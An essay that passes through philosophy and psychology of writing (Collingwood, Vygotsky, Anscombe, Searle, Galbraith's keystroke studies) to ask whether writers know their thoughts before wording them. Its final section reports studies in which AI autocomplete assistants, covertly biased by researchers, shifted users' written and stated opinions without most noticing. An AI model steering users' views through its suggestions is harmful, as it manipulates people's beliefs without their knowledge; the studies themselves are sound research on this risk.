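The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood had described a similar search in the arts in *The Principles of Art* (1938). A man first notices only that something is disturbing him, and all he can say is "I feel . . . I don't know what I feel." He finds out what the emotion is by expressing it. Naming it as "I am angry" only puts it in a class, whereas expressing it shows how this anger differs from any other. Collingwood concludes that no true artist can set out to write a tragedy, because he would have to know what he was going to express before he had expressed it.

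Collingwood anticipates the argument against checklists. The artist, he writes, "does not want a thing of a certain kind, he wants a certain thing", so making something similar clear is no use to him. But Collingwood does not conclude that the emotion was complete before the artist found words for it. He says both that there are no unexpressed emotions and that an emotion must exist before the activity of expressing it. He reconciles these claims by distinguishing levels of experience. Raw feelings come first and already show in the body, for example when a person flushes or gives a start. When the person becomes conscious of them, he forms a new, conscious emotion and its expression at the same time.

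Collingwood insists that a theory of art must explain how an artist can say "I am not satisfied with that line" and try another. He thinks the artist remembers what it was like to express himself successfully on other occasions and notices that this attempt is different. That memory would tell a poet that a line had failed, but it would not help her reject a line that perfectly expressed a similar emotion, since that would also be a success of a kind. Collingwood could answer that she would still feel oppressed by the emotion she had not expressed, but then she would be guided by her sense of relief rather than her memory of other poems.

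Collingwood's account also leaves room for some intentions to come before the words. He distinguishes expressing an emotion from trying to arouse one in an audience, which he regards as a craft with an aim fixed in advance. In his view, speakers express an emotion first to themselves. A communicative intention in Grice's sense is always directed at an audience, so someone could know what effect she wanted to have on her reader and still have to discover what she felt. The tenant who wants to embarrass her letting agent may be in this position.

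### Vygotsky on completing a thought

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky made a similar claim about thought in general. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he writes that thought "is restructured as it is transformed into speech" and that it is completed in the word, not expressed in it. This is close to Merleau-Ponty's claim that speech accomplishes thought. The 1986 English edition, *Thought and Language*, has a stronger wording, in which thought "comes into existence through" words. The difference matters because a thought can be completed in words only if part of it already exists.

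Vygotsky's examples support the weaker wording. "The clock fell" can answer someone who asks why the clock has stopped, where the new information is the fall, or someone who has heard a crash and asks what fell, where the new information is the clock. The same words express different thoughts, so there must be more to a thought than the sentence that states it. Vygotsky accordingly describes an inner level of meaning whose syntax does not match the grammar of the spoken sentence. In another passage, quoted in *A cloud shedding a shower of words*, he considers a fictional character who cannot find words for his thought, and gives a qualified yes to the question of whether the man knows what he is going to think about.

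Vygotsky's evidence for restructuring comes mainly from children. A toddler's first word expresses the meaning of a whole phrase, and the child divides this undivided thought into parts as it learns to build sentences. This plausibly explains how people come to have thoughts with parts, but it does not show that an adult's objection acquires its parts as she puts it into words. Vygotsky believed that a thought goes through a small development each time someone puts it into words, but that claim needs separate evidence.

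### Talking to oneself

A similar puzzle arises when we talk to ourselves. In *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, Marta Jorba takes up a puzzle from Felicity Deamer and considers someone who tells herself "I think I will read the Odyssey this summer." If she already knows this, she seems to learn nothing from saying it. If she doesn't know it, it is unclear how she could intend to communicate it. This is awkward for Grice's account of meaning, in which a speaker tells the hearer something about the speaker's own mind.

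Some philosophers reply that we infer our thoughts from what we say to ourselves, much as we infer other people's thoughts from what they say. Gilbert Ryle wrote of overhearing our own silent monologues. Peter Carruthers argues that a thought becomes available to the rest of the mind only when it is attached to something perceptible, such as the sound of words in inner speech. On this view, the woman does not need to know the thought before she says it to herself, because the inner sentence is her evidence for it.

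This explains the Odyssey example well enough, but not the seminar example very well. The man's false starts were also sentences in inner speech. If he learned his thoughts only by interpreting such sentences, he should have taken each false start for his objection. He must have used something other than the words to recognize that they were wrong. Alshanetsky (2020), in *The Meno Paradox of Reflection*, also denies that we can solve his puzzle by saying that we interpret ourselves, or that we make a thought ours by settling on it.

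Jorba's main objection is that people seem to think consciously without inner speech. Some report thoughts with neither words nor images, which psychologists call unsymbolised thinking. Others report little or no inner speech, which Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan call anendophasia. It would be strange to say that these people cannot know what they are thinking. Their reports are evidence against the idea that all private thinking is silent talk, though a person without an inner voice may still work out ideas in pictures or on paper. But the reports do not show that a wordless thought can be as specific as a particular objection to a philosopher's argument.

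Bart Geurts argues instead that we talk to ourselves to make commitments, not to pass on information. Telling myself that I will read the Odyssey commits me to reading it. Deamer objects that this account does not fit questions or plain assertions, and that the commitment seems to depend on some earlier mental event.

Jorba herself thinks that a thought can be fully determinate without words, and that we can still learn something by putting it into words, much as naming an emotion lets us know it in a new way. Once in words, the thought can also play a different role in later thinking. She allows that some thoughts are never put into words and that others consist entirely of the inner sentence, with no earlier thought behind it. Her view is more believable than a single rule for all thinking. But it does not solve Alshanetsky's puzzle, because the wordless thinker Jorba describes already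 knows what they are thinking, and the man at the seminar does not.

### What recognising the right words proves

When the man rejects a good objection because it is not his, that is evidence that something in him already distinguished it from his own. But his reason for rejecting it matters. Alshanetsky observes that when we judge a wording, we consider how another competent speaker would interpret it. Someone may therefore delete a sentence because a reader would misunderstand it, or because it would not get a plumber to come. The second reason shows that the writer had an aim, but not that she had a determinate thought.

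Accepting a sentence proves less. The man might have accepted a different objection if he had written that one first, just as the tenant might have been equally sure of a complaint about her rent. He may also be comparing the final sentence with what his thought has become after an hour of drafting. In some experiments, speakers have even accepted a word they did not say as their own. The man can sincerely believe that this was his objection all along and still be wrong about what he had in mind when it first struck him.

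## Anscombe's argument that an intention is part of the act

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was a mistake to start by treating a writer's intention as a state of mind. The prior-thought view and the formation view both start there, and disagree about when that state acquired its content. According to Wiseman, in *G. E. M. Anscombe*, Donald Davidson called Anscombe's short, difficult book *Intention* (1957) the most important work on action since Aristotle.

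Anscombe thought we should first consider what people do to find out what they intend, though we are tempted to look in their minds and consider what they do last. Someone who sees the tenant at her laptop can immediately say that she is writing an email, and in saying so has probably named something she intends. According to the act view, which comes from Anscombe, an intention is part of what the act is, so it need not be a separate event before the act.

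Holton, in *Anscombe II*, quotes Anscombe's example of someone going upstairs. Asked why, he might say "I am going to fetch my camera", "I am fetching my camera" or "in order to fetch my camera". The first answer states a plan, the second describes an action already under way and the third gives a purpose, but here it makes no difference which he says. Anscombe wanted to explain why plan, action and purpose usually go together.

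### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it is a request for a reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this sense of the question with a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." If she explains that she has failed all the others, she is giving evidence for a prediction, but if she explains that she wants to annoy her parents, she is giving a reason for acting and has expressed an intention.

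The question "Why?" does not apply when someone didn't know she was doing the thing she is asked about. If the tenant had typed "emial" and someone asked her why, she would say she didn't know she had. But the question does apply when the answer is "for no particular reason", just as "How much money do you have in your pocket?" applies when the answer is "none". The tenant may have had no reason to write "about the hot water" instead of "regarding the hot water", but she still wrote it intentionally.

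A writer can choose her words intentionally without planning each one. In *Doing Art and Doing Other Things*, Chodat points out that nobody seriously thinks artists plan every word or brushstroke, and that this lack of planning does not make the words arbitrary. He cites Anscombe's remark that people do not deliberate about an acquired skill.

Speaks objects that self-deceived people act intentionally without knowing why. The tenant might sincerely say that she was only informing the agent, when in fact she wanted to humiliate him. This is a good objection to any definition that requires people to know their real reasons. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the question "Why?" applies, since the tenant has a reason but has given the wrong one.

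### One act under several descriptions

A man sawing a plank may also be sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not know that he is doing the other two things. Anscombe concludes that an act is intentional only under some of its descriptions.

Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps contaminated water into a house because he wants to kill the people inside. He moves his arm up and down, which works the pump, which fills the house's water supply, which poisons the people. Each description answers the question "Why?" about the one before. Anscombe argues that he is performing one action, which we can describe in four ways.

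The tenant moves her fingers to type a sentence, types it to tell the agent that two emails went unanswered, and tells him this to get a plumber. These purposes need not be separate events in her mind. Anscombe says it would be absurd to set out such reasoning in full as an account of what goes on in someone's head, because it describes an order in the action.

She also denies that calling an action intentional mentions some extra feature of it. One reason to agree is that the same arm movement can be intentional as pumping water but unintentional as making the pump squeak, so an inner event that merely accompanied the movement could not make the difference. A defender of inner intentions can reasonably reply that the event represents the movement as pumping and not as squeaking, so the case for the act view needs more than this argument.

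Anscombe makes a better argument with a variation on the example, in which the man knows the water is poisoned but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. If that is true, he is not poisoning anyone intentionally, though he may be just as much to blame. But he cannot make it true by saying it to himself as he pumps, and we would not believe him if pumping was never his job. Similarly, the tenant can tell herself she is only passing on information, but this will be hard to believe if she has copied in the agent's manager.

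### Knowing what one is writing without reading it

We usually know where our arms and legs are without looking or relying on a sensation such as a tingle in the knee. Anscombe calls this knowledge without observation, and thinks we know our intentional actions in the same way. She contrasts this with the case of someone who, asked why he is ringing a bell, replies, "Good heavens! I didn't know I was ringing it!" Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* quotes her comparison with writing, in which the eyes are only an aid. The tenant looks at the screen to keep her typing straight, but she knows without looking that she is writing to her letting agent.

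In Davidson's counterexample, a man presses hard as he writes to make ten carbon copies, but cannot tell whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If all ten come out, he has made them intentionally, though he did not know he was doing it. Speaks reports that Kieran Setiya repairs the argument by requiring only that anyone who acts intentionally be doing something they believe they are doing. The man meets this condition because he knows he is writing. Similarly, the tenant may not know whether she is embarrassing the agent, but she knows that she is complaining to him.

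The weakened claim is plausible, but it does not favour the act view over its rivals. Sarah Paul, in *How We Know What We're Doing*, argues that intentions are distinct mental attitudes and that we infer what we are doing from them. If so, the tenant knows what she is writing because she knows what she intends to write. Speaks also warns against confusing how we find out about something with what it is. Physicists detect electrons by blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on the blips. Likewise, we may learn people's intentions from their actions even if the intentions are separate states that cause those actions.

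### The shopping list

Anscombe's most famous example shows what is distinctive about this knowledge. A man shops with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the end the two lists should match. If the shopping list has butter on it and the man has bought margarine, he has made a mistake in what he did, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change it.

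The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that practical thought relates to action as a shopping list relates to the basket, while other thought relates to its object as a detective's list of what the shopper buys relates to the basket. A writer's grasp of what she is writing should therefore work like a shopping list. When the tenant sees "emial" on the screen, she corrects the text, whereas a stranger transcribing her email would have to copy the error.

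The shopping-list comparison fits drafting less well. When the tenant deleted "Could someone please look at the boiler?", she had typed exactly the sentence she was trying to type. If she was following a list, it was a more general one, with "complaint" on it but perhaps nothing about silence. Writers also reread a sentence that turned out differently than they expected and decide to keep it, as a shopper might find margarine in the basket and decide to have that instead. A writer often works out what she intends to say as she writes. The act view explains how her words can count as intentional throughout, but not how much she intended when she started.

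Anscombe also imagines writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. If the chalk fails, no words appear, yet it seems she would have given the same account of what she was doing. She quotes Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, as saying that the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment. Her readers disagree about how much she meant to concede. John McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes, insists that one knows what one is doing only if it is actually happening. The literary theorist Walter Benn Michaels, in *Eyes Wide Shut*, suggests that she is failing to write "I am a fool". This seems the best description, and we can give it only because we know what she was trying to write, which we could not learn from the chalk or the movements of her arm.

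### What one was going to say

*Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* (Teichman 2022) uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on everyday psychological concepts to explain that of Anscombe, his pupil. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein discusses a speaker who is interrupted and can later say how she was going to finish. He denies that she must already have thought the rest of the sentence, though her ability to finish it seems to be good evidence for the prior-thought view. He compares her to someone following a line of thought from brief notes. The notes would have allowed other continuations, but she remembers the one she was going to give rather than choosing between them.

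Suppose the phone rings when the tenant has typed "This is my third email about the hot water, and". Ten minutes later, she adds "nobody has answered the first two." On the act view, she can truly say that she was going to write this, just as someone stopped on the way to the station can say where he was going. Neither needs to have rehearsed the rest. But she might equally have gone on to ask for a rent reduction, which raises the question of what makes her report true. On Wittgenstein's account, the situation and her earlier thoughts held plenty to help her continue. That may not be enough if they would have helped her just as much to ask for the reduction.

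He also considers whether someone can say "bububu" and mean "If it doesn't rain I shall go for a walk". He thinks they can't, because we can mean something only in a language. If meaning something were an inner act that we added to a sound, we should be able to add it to any sound, including "bububu".

Michaels (2025), in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, imagines a case where a speaker could mean something by "bububu". Someone in his Wittgenstein reading group asks about his afternoon plans, and he answers "bububu". Elmar Unnsteinsson had explained Wittgenstein's original case by saying that a speaker would not normally believe he could communicate his plans this way. Michaels replies that the speaker might say it only to himself while looking at the clouds. In his view, the remark only has to make sense to the speaker, who could answer the question "Why are you saying that?"

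The reading group example supports Wittgenstein. "Bububu" has a use there because the members know the passage, and the speaker does not need to make a greater mental effort to mean something by it. But a defender of the prior-thought view can accept all this and still say that the thought about the walk came first and that the speaker needed a language to express it.

### Intentions that nobody carries out

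The act view is hardest to defend when someone intends to do something but never does it. In his paper "Intending" (1978), Davidson discusses someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts, so there is no act for the intention to be part of. Davidson had earlier hoped to explain intentions without treating them as separate states, but such cases changed his mind. He argued that if a person can be in this state without acting, it would be strange if the state were missing whenever the person did act.

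Anscombe knew of such cases. Holton quotes her concession that an intention can be complete although it "remains a purely interior thing." At the end of *Intention*, she says that her account also covers intentions for the future, because a statement such as "I am going to write to the agent" expresses an intention when her question "Why?" applies to it. Her test identifies statements that express intentions, but it doesn't explain what the tenant's intention consisted of between breakfast and evening if she said nothing.

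One answer is that the tenant had already begun to act. Haddock quotes Matthias Haase's example of a man who truly says "I'm walking from a to z" while he is still on the sofa with the plans in his hand. This could cover the tenant if she spent her lunch break looking for the agent's address, but it hardly covers the man who never touches a piece of wood. Holton also cites Wittgenstein's remark that "I am planning my trip" reports something one is in the middle of doing, while "I intend" does not. Wittgenstein is right that the tenant was not engaged in intending all day, but she could still have had the intention all day, just as she believed all day that Paris is in France without being engaged in believing it.

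Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains what such a state is for. Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, which are usually incomplete and get filled in as people go. Once the tenant has decided to email the agent that evening, she can stop wondering whether to do so, will turn down an invitation that would prevent it, and has to work out what to say. Her intention affects her day before she types anything. I could not explain this by describing only what she does at the keyboard, so Davidson and Bratman seem right that some intentions exist before the act. Bratman's account does not imply that she had settled the content of her complaint, since an incomplete plan can leave that open.

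### Whether Searle's distinction settles the dispute

John Searle distinguishes prior intentions, like the one the tenant formed at breakfast, from intentions in action, like the one she has as she types. This distinction seems to offer a way to accept both sides. In *Intentionality* (1983), he gives the example of a driver who forms a prior intention to go to the office but not to change from second gear to third, yet changes gear intentionally.

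Searle's distinction answers part of the question about time. The tenant had a prior intention to complain, and she could choose the words "nobody has answered" without having planned them, just as the driver changes gear without having planned to. But her choice of words may have determined what her complaint was, while changing gear does not alter where the driver is going. The distinction leaves open whether that content was part of her intention at breakfast or only of her intention while typing.

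Anscombe's argument does not settle what an intention is. Searle discusses William James's description of a patient who had no feeling in his arm. With his eyes closed, the patient tried to raise the arm while someone held it down, and was surprised that it had not moved. Searle says that the patient had an intention in action, the mental component that causes the movement when an action succeeds, but that the movement did not occur. For Anscombe, "intentional" refers to a form of description of events, and the patient, like the writer with the broken chalk, is someone failing to do a particular thing. Searle can therefore agree with her that an intention need not come before the act, but not that the two are inseparable.

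### The argument among literary critics

Critics have argued for decades about whether an author's intention determines what a text means. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley accepted that a poem's words "come out of a head, not a hat", but held that what caused the poem does not determine its meaning. Michaels thinks they went wrong by treating the intention as a cause. He uses the philosopher Stanley Cavell's phrase "bad picture" for the idea that the intention is in the author's head and the work is somewhere else. He says that on Anscombe's account, an intention is not an "entity" that exists before the act or independently of it.

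That claim is too strong for the tenant's intention at breakfast, but Michaels needs it only for what she meant by her sentence. He also holds that a text means only what its author meant. He and Steven Knapp defended this view in 1982 with the example of a poem that waves leave on a beach. Anscombe's account of action does not establish it, since someone could accept her account and still think that words have a meaning of their own. Cavell may not have agreed with Michaels's view. Chodat quotes Cavell's remark that a work of art, unlike a statement, does not express "some particular intention".

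Michaels made these points in the online journal *nonsite* in December 2025, while discussing books by Jensen Suther and Timothy Bewes, and both replied. Suther, in *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, agrees that reading always involves the author's intention, but objects that on Michaels's account nobody could fail to do what they intended. He contrasts a "mean girl", who pays a rival ambiguous compliments on purpose, with a "soft boy", who is trying to be kind and turns out to be mean. He also argues that anyone who intends to tell a joke is attempting something that has its own standard of success, so if nobody laughs, the fault may lie in a confused intention and not just in the audience.

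In *Reply to Suther and Bewes*, Michaels uses the compliment "You're looking better." If the soft boy meant it kindly and his friend misunderstood, he failed to cheer his friend up, but he still meant it kindly. If he was deceiving himself, he intended to be mean all along and has only now realized it.

In Anscombe's example, a shopper with butter on his list comes home with margarine. He has failed by the standard of his own list, which is the kind of failure Suther wants to allow for, so Suther is right that an intention can include a standard of success. But the shopper still set out to buy butter, so Michaels is right that missing the standard does not alter the intention. Suther's best example is a writer whose intention was vague to begin with. If she had only a rough idea of the joke, there may have been no definite joke for her to get wrong.

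In *What if?*, Bewes denies that intention has any priority in interpretation. He accepts that intentions contribute to a work's meaning but not that they determine it. Intention, he says, is "eminently separable from itself", as readers of Marx and Freud know. He cites Toni Morrison's argument that the history of Black people in America can be read in novels by Ernest Hemingway and Willa Cather, whatever the two writers intended. He also complains that Michaels's idea of intention has become broad enough to include almost anything a critic might find.

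Michaels answers that an author can intend something without having the concept for it. If Hemingway used a Black character's supposed inferiority to make a white character look manly, he was doing something racist on purpose, whether or not he would have called it that. This argument is convincing about what Hemingway did with the character, but less convincing about everything the novel reveals about his society. Michaels does limit what counts as intended. If someone sincerely argues for a false conclusion, a reader may see that it is false, but its falsity is not part of what the author meant. Bewes could reply that what a novel reveals is often the most interesting thing about it. The two would then disagree mainly about whether to call this the novel's meaning.

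### Being able to say why one wrote it

A friend reading the tenant's email over her shoulder could also explain why she wrote "nobody has answered the first two". He might correctly say that she wanted to embarrass the agent. But he is in the detective's position, because he infers it from the words and what he knows about her. If the email had been different, he would have explained it differently.

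On the act view, the tenant's own answer has to come from the understanding that guided her as she typed. If the sentence sounded friendly, she would have a reason to change it, while the friend would only have a reason to change his explanation of it. She does not need to have planned the sentence or thought about her purpose while typing, and she can say "no particular reason" about some of her words. But Anscombe argues that if people only ever gave that answer, intentional action would not exist.

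Anything that produces text but can explain its sentences only as the friend does would not meet this requirement, however good its explanations. This matters for language models, which readily answer questions about why they wrote something. But having an intention may not require being able to answer in words. Anscombe also discusses intention in animals, and Michaels quotes her example of a cat that crouches and slinks because it is stalking a bird. The cat can't tell us why, but we can see whether it changes direction when the bird moves. Similarly, we could change the circumstances while a writer is partway through a text and see whether the next words still serve the same purpose.

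## What studies of writers at work have found

Before about 1980, most of the evidence came from what writers said about themselves. Since then, psychologists have studied writers much as Anscombe recommended, by looking at what they do. They have asked people to think aloud as they write, logged their keystrokes and, more recently, observed how they respond when a language model suggests the next words.

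### What writers say

The German writer Heinrich von Kleist made an early case for thinking by talking, in an essay written as a letter to a friend. In Pastelegram's English version, *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts While Speaking*, he advises the friend to take any problem he can't solve by reflection and explain it to the next acquaintance he meets. The acquaintance need not be clever, because the point is for the speaker to enlighten himself. Sea Urchin's *heinrich von kleist gedanken beim reden*, which dates the essay to 1805, quotes his explanation of how this works. He has "only to begin boldly", and his mind then has to find an end for the sentence. By the time he reaches that end, his mind has turned a confused idea into a clear one.

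Kleist starts with a confused idea, so he does not claim that speech makes thoughts out of nothing. The German title's word for the process, "Verfertigung", comes from "fertig", meaning finished. *About the gradual processing of thoughts while talking*, a rougher translation, also describes the opposite experience, in which people attract everyone's attention and then seem not to know what they wanted to say. Kleist thinks they probably had a clear thought and lost it in the switch from thinking to expressing. He therefore believed that some thoughts are clear before anyone speaks.

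Writers have described both discovering their ideas through writing and having them beforehand. Joan Didion said in "Why I Write" (1976) that she wrote entirely to find out what she was thinking. Edgar Allan Poe claimed in "The Philosophy of Composition" (1846) that he had worked out "The Raven" step by step, like a mathematical problem. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) quotes Albert Einstein as saying that he "very rarely" thought in words, and that a thought came first and he might try to express it in words afterwards.

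These reports are good evidence that people experience writing differently, but it is hard to conclude much else from them. Didion's "find out" could mean either discovering a thought she already had or forming one on the page. Poe says that he began by settling the poem's length, effect, tone and refrain, but someone could settle all of these without knowing what the poem would say. He also wrote his account after the poem had made him famous, when it suited him to seem in full control. Einstein may have had pictures in mind, but a picture can leave open details that a writer has to settle to write a sentence.

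### Thinking aloud

Linda Flower and John Hayes tried to observe writing more directly by asking people to say whatever they were thinking as they wrote. Their 1980 model, as described in Baaijen and Galbraith's *Discovery Through Writing*, divides writing into planning, translating and reviewing. Planning includes generating content, organising it and setting goals. Translating turns the ideas into text, and reviewing involves reading and editing that text. The writer can switch between these processes at any moment, and a "monitor" controls when she does.

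The model fits the prior-thought view only loosely, even though the word "translating" suggests that view. A writer who goes back to planning after every sentence may get her next idea from the sentence she has just written. Flower and Hayes also found that experienced writers considered alternatives at every level, from what the task was down to single words. Children rarely did this, and Flower and Hayes summed up the children's attitude as "if you can think it, it goes in the paper". The two researchers thought experienced writers make discoveries because they have to work out what would succeed with a reader.

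Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia developed this into a contrast between two ways of writing. In knowledge telling, the writer puts down what she remembers in the order she remembers it, and revises only the surface. In knowledge transforming, she changes and rearranges her ideas to suit her purpose, and her understanding of what she is trying to say develops as she writes. The tenant would have been knowledge telling if she had listed the cold showers, the boiler and the emails as they occurred to her. If she instead noticed that the agent could excuse a broken boiler but not his silence, and rebuilt the email around that, she was transforming her knowledge and may have learned what her grievance was in the process.

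Research on outlines gives the prior-thought view some support. Ronald Kellogg repeatedly found that people write better texts if they outline them first. In some of his studies, a tone sounded at intervals and the writers reported what they were doing at that moment. Those with an outline had mostly finished generating and organising ideas before they began drafting, so they could concentrate on wording. People can therefore settle much of their content before they draft. But an outline is itself written in words, so the studies do not show that the content was settled before any wording.

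Asking writers to think aloud may change how they write. Researchers who used this method tended to classify all sentence production as translating, so they could not have seen an idea form halfway through a sentence. According to Baaijen and Galbraith, these researchers also assumed that transforming ideas improves the writer's understanding, but did not measure it.

### Galbraith's theory of how ideas form in sentences

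David Galbraith thinks that much of what we know about a topic is stored in the strengths of connections between many simple units, rather than as separate ideas. He takes this model from connectionism, an approach to the mind that uses networks like the neural networks behind language models. In his account, a question or a half-written paragraph activates many of these units, which pass activation to one another until the network settles into a pattern. This pattern is the content, which the writer then puts into words in a burst, meaning part of a sentence typed quickly and without a pause.

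The pattern only partly fits what the writer knows, so the burst she has just written sets off another round of settling, and the next burst corrects or extends the first. Galbraith calls the fixed set of connections the writer's disposition towards the topic. On this theory, the tenant's disposition could have included everything about the flat, the agent and the past six days without containing the complaint she eventually made. Typing "I have had no hot water for six days" would have changed what came to mind next.

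Galbraith's theory gives the formation view a mechanism and supports it at the scale of a paragraph or an essay, but it supports the prior-thought view for a few words at a time. Within each burst, the network settles before the writer finds the words, so she has a short-lived message to translate.

Galbraith also accepts that we store some ideas explicitly, as memories of particular things we have thought or said. Rearranging these ideas to suit a reader makes them more coherent and improves the text, but does not by itself produce new content. He therefore expects writers to discover the most when they both write spontaneously and reorganise the result.

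Galbraith's early experiments compared high self-monitors, who adapt what they say to their audience, with low self-monitors, who say much the same to everyone. High self-monitors produced more new ideas when they made notes than when they wrote full text, and more with an outline than without. Low self-monitors did the reverse. Both groups reported similar changes in understanding. Galbraith concluded that some people get their new ideas mainly from planning and others mainly from writing sentences. If he is right, Poe, who said he planned his work in advance, and Didion, who said she wrote to find out what she was thinking, could both have been telling the truth.

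### Logging the keystrokes

Veerle Baaijen and Galbraith published a more direct test in 2018. They recruited 84 Dutch students, half high and half low self-monitors, and analysed results from 78. Each student had to write an article for the university newspaper on whether our growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good thing.

All the students first spent ten minutes listing ideas, and the researchers then took the lists away. For the next five minutes, one group, chosen at random, wrote a single sentence summing up their opinion, while the other made a structured outline. Everyone then had half an hour to write the article, with their plan beside them. Immediately before and after writing, they rated how much they felt they knew about the topic, from 1 (very little) to 7 (a great deal). Two writing tutors graded the articles on a nine-point scale for qualities such as coherence,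 originality and tone.

Baaijen and Galbraith constructed two measures from software logs of every keystroke. On the first, which concerned sentences, students who paused for a long time before a sentence and then typed it cleanly scored high for control. Those who paused briefly, typed in short bursts and kept changing what they had just typed counted as spontaneous. The second measured to what extent a student wrote the article straight through, rather than going back to insert, move or rework earlier parts.

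| | One-sentence plan | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| Change in understanding | Larger for students who wrote spontaneously | Generally small, and negative for students who wrote spontaneously |
| Quality of the article | Highest for students who controlled their sentences and reworked the structure | No significant link with either measure |

Students who reworked the structure also tended to gain more understanding, though the correlation was weak (about 0.24). The older theory predicts this too, but it also predicts that understanding should grow when writers control their sentences carefully, and that better articles should go with bigger gains. The study found neither pattern. Among students who wrote from a one-sentence plan, spontaneous writing tended to go with both gains in understanding and poorer articles. Baaijen and Galbraith suggest that a writer cannot follow her own thought as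 it unfolds and make it clear to a reader at the same time.

This is the best evidence from writing research for the formation view, but I would not rely heavily on it alone. The researchers chose who made an outline but did not control who wrote spontaneously, so a student who was already having new ideas might have typed in short, much-revised bursts because of them. The study was also small for the number of interactions it tested. In one analysis, a single student accounted for an entire effect, and the researchers removed that student's data. The strong differences between high and low self-monitors in Galbraith's earlier work mostly did not reappear. And if the students gave their first rating after planning, that rating would already have reflected anything they learned from making an outline.

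Keystrokes are also ambiguous. *Aligning keystrokes with cognitive processes in writing* points out that a burst of typing may be someone's first formulation of a thought or an attempt to improve the wording of an old one. A text's quality is also hard to predict from keystrokes. In *Early prediction of writing quality using keystroke logging* (2022), researchers did only slightly better than if they had always guessed the most common grade band.

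### When putting things into words gets in the way

Laboratory research offers a rough counterpart to Kleist's speakers, who lose a clear thought as they begin to talk. Schooler and colleagues studied insight problems, in which people get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In one well-known example, a man dies in a car accident and his son is taken to hospital, where the doctor says "This child is my son!" The answer is that the doctor is the boy's mother.

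In the first experiment, students worked on six insight problems. Two minutes into each, some stopped to write down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword. The students who wrote solved 36% of the problems, and those who did the crossword solved 46%. A second experiment added a group that worked without a break. This group did about as well as the crossword group, so the gap came from writing hurting performance rather than from the crossword providing a useful rest.

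In the third and fourth experiments, thinking aloud made students worse at insight problems, by 35 percentage points in the fourth, but hardly affected their performance on logic puzzles of similar difficulty. People may feel committed to an approach once they have announced it, so the researchers told some students to try a new one if they got stuck. Talking still harmed their performance. The researchers concluded that talking draws attention to the parts of thinking that we can easily report and away from the rest.

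Other researchers have had mixed results. Fleck and Weisberg found no harm from thinking aloud. In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty compared 40 people who worked silently with 40 who thought aloud, and found that thinking aloud did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, Kiyokawa and Dienes (2020) reanalysed earlier data and concluded that some researchers had been wrong to report no effect.

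Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) found a larger effect when they tested 120 students in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*. In one problem, students had to move one line in a five-line drawing of a deer to make the deer face another way. Of the students who worked silently, 57% solved it, compared with 13% of those who had to talk. On a puzzle that required replacing letters with numbers, talking raised the success rate from 30% to 80%. The study used only one problem of each kind, so the differences may be specific to those two problems. The deer problem is spatial, so its result also fits what Gilhooly and colleagues found.

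Psychologists first noticed this kind of interference, called verbal overshadowing, in memory for faces, where the finding has held up. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that people who described a robber were less likely to pick him out afterwards. The difference was 4% if they described him straight after the robbery and 16% if they waited twenty minutes.

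I think the insight effect is probably real for some problems, and if so, not all useful thinking is silent speech. But this does not show that the students had a complete thought without words, since those who failed had not yet found the answer. They were also describing their methods, which is different from trying to state a thought. A more relevant detail is that a few students in the second experiment wrote down the correct solution to a problem about a pyramid without realising it was correct, so they had the right words but had not grasped the answer.

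### Accepting a language model's words

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when writers read an assistant's suggestions for the next words before finding their own. People wrote a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. The assistant ran on a model based on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. The researchers showed 19 of the writers replays of their sessions and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

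The assistant typically made a suggestion after the writer had paused for two seconds, the same length of pause that Baaijen and Galbraith used to mark the end of a burst. If Galbraith is right, the writer's next idea is taking shape during this pause, and the assistant introduces someone else's idea instead. The interviews fit this account. Suggestions often appeared before writers had finished working out their own ideas, and the writers turned to deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion. An idea they accepted gave them a direction to develop. They still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

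Bhat and colleagues also found that topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished piece, even after they accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The assistant based its suggestions on what the person had written so far, so part of this effect may be due to it suggesting topics the writer was already approaching.

Experiments that compare assisted and unassisted writers give clearer evidence of influence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 participants answered the same question about social media. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph supporting the view it was biased toward, and they were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

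Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this to other public issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports that participants moved towards the assistant's position both in their writing and in a later survey, and that most were unaware of its bias. Naaman told Scientific American that warning people before or after they wrote made no difference. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this happens because people who use the suggestions are in effect writing the biased view themselves, and writing a view can change what a person believes.

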